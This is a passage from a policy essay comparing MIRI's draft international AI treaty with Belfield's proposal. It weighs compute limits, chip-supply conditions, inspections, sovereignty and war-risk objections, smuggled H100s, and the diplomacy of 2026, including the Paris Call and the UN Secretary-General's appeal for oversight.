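| Leading countries | United States and China | United States and its allies, probably without China |
| Training | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed ban, but extra checks above about 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who can buy AI chips | Members | Countries that meet the safeguards |
| Where inspectors go | Clusters larger than 16 H100s | At first, only the largest clusters |
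| Force against outsiders | As a last resort | None proposed |

Belfield's audits would probably miss the national cloud, because a 16-megawatt site is not among the largest and its chips would take 292 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The condition on chip supply would be more useful if it began early enough, because the host would then have to pass the agency's check before buying 10,000 H100s.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, strain relations with China and divide countries into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Belfield responds that US export controls already have these effects, and that the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to qualify. This is a good answer for a country that the United States now refuses to supply, but not for one like Kenya, which currently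 needs no location-based licence to buy American chips and would face a new condition.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to the MIRI draft is that it punishes countries for breaking rules they never accepted. MIRI replies that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and that any country can join. Whether this is convincing depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. In a 2023 survey cited in the draft, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. A government that shared this fear might accept harsh measures, but others would think powerful countries were protecting their lead. Still, refusing to sell AI chips is a mild form of coercion that governments already use. The limits on ordinary server chips are harder to justify, because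 they could harm public services that have nothing to do with AI.

Smaller members would also have little say. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed, so Kenya could join and later be subject to a rule it had no vote on. It could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its larger chip clusters or let the technical body disable them. MIRI argues that no agreement can work without the United States and China, that a small council can act quickly, and that other countries could join it later. It also thinks the alternative is worse, because one company's leaders might control superintelligence.

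These reasons justify including the two powers, but not excluding everyone else. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of 15 countries, ten of them elected. A majority could order an inspection, so no single country could have protected a secret project with a veto. That is fairer to host countries, but it might also discourage Washington or Beijing from signing.

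Hosts would have grounds to worry about spying. The draft requires inspectors to protect secrets, forbids them to remove storage devices from training sites, and allows more automated checks at sensitive places. But the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China and may not "filter or withhold information", so a host could not rely on these protections to keep its hospital files from either government.

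Better technology might let inspectors check AI training without seeing confidential data, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggest. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, outlines equipment that rival countries could add to existing data centres. This work is at an early stage. Cankaya's paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to point out mistakes in it. In the meantime, the technical body could keep information about a host's ordinary servers to itself, though the draft agreement would have to change to allow this.

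The risk of war is more serious. MIRI replies that governments would attack a project they thought could kill everyone whether or not an agreement existed, so having rules is safer. An attacker would have to explain its aims publicly, stop once the threat was gone and take no territory, and the Council would review what it had done. This is reasonable if the evidence is clear, but from outside, the national cloud would look like a government building with a large power supply. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Even an attack on the right target can make later inspections harder, as it has in Iran. Only members promise not to retaliate, so the host and its allies would be free to, as would the developer's government if it had left the agreement.

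Finally, many chips are already unaccounted for. MIRI estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which is 10 to 100 times the number at the hypothetical site. It thinks governments could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. It proposes searching sales records, rewarding owners who come forward and letting the remaining chips wear out.

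The ban on research is meant to stop those chips from becoming more useful. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress used earlier, about 370 H100s could do in three years' time what now takes 10,000. The ban would slow progress in member countries, but researchers elsewhere could continue. MIRI partly concedes this point. One of the papers in its *Summary* (2026) of its workshop research discusses how governments might lose the option to control AI if they wait too long.

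### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments are a long way from an agreement like this. MIRI expects one to develop in stages. The United States and China would start by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking the chips within its borders. They would then exchange information about their most powerful systems, test ways of checking each other and negotiate limits. Other countries would join later.

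MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this to the Second World War, when the Western Allies and the Soviet Union fought together against Germany. MIRI admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the threat from AI is less clear and does not come from a hostile country. That is a large difference, since Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when the alliance formed.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is much more modest. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. The article mentions no right to inspect data centres. Testing a company's models would not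 reveal a secret training site, because the developer would choose which models to submit.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal cannot oblige any country to admit inspectors. Governments would have to negotiate inspections, and "oversight" could mean anything from an annual report to visits at 24 hours' notice.

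According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Harack and colleagues note that an agreement between countries may depend on their being able to check each other's compliance, so this work could make one more likely. A rule on finance could come sooner, because lenders and builders already know how much power a data centre will use.
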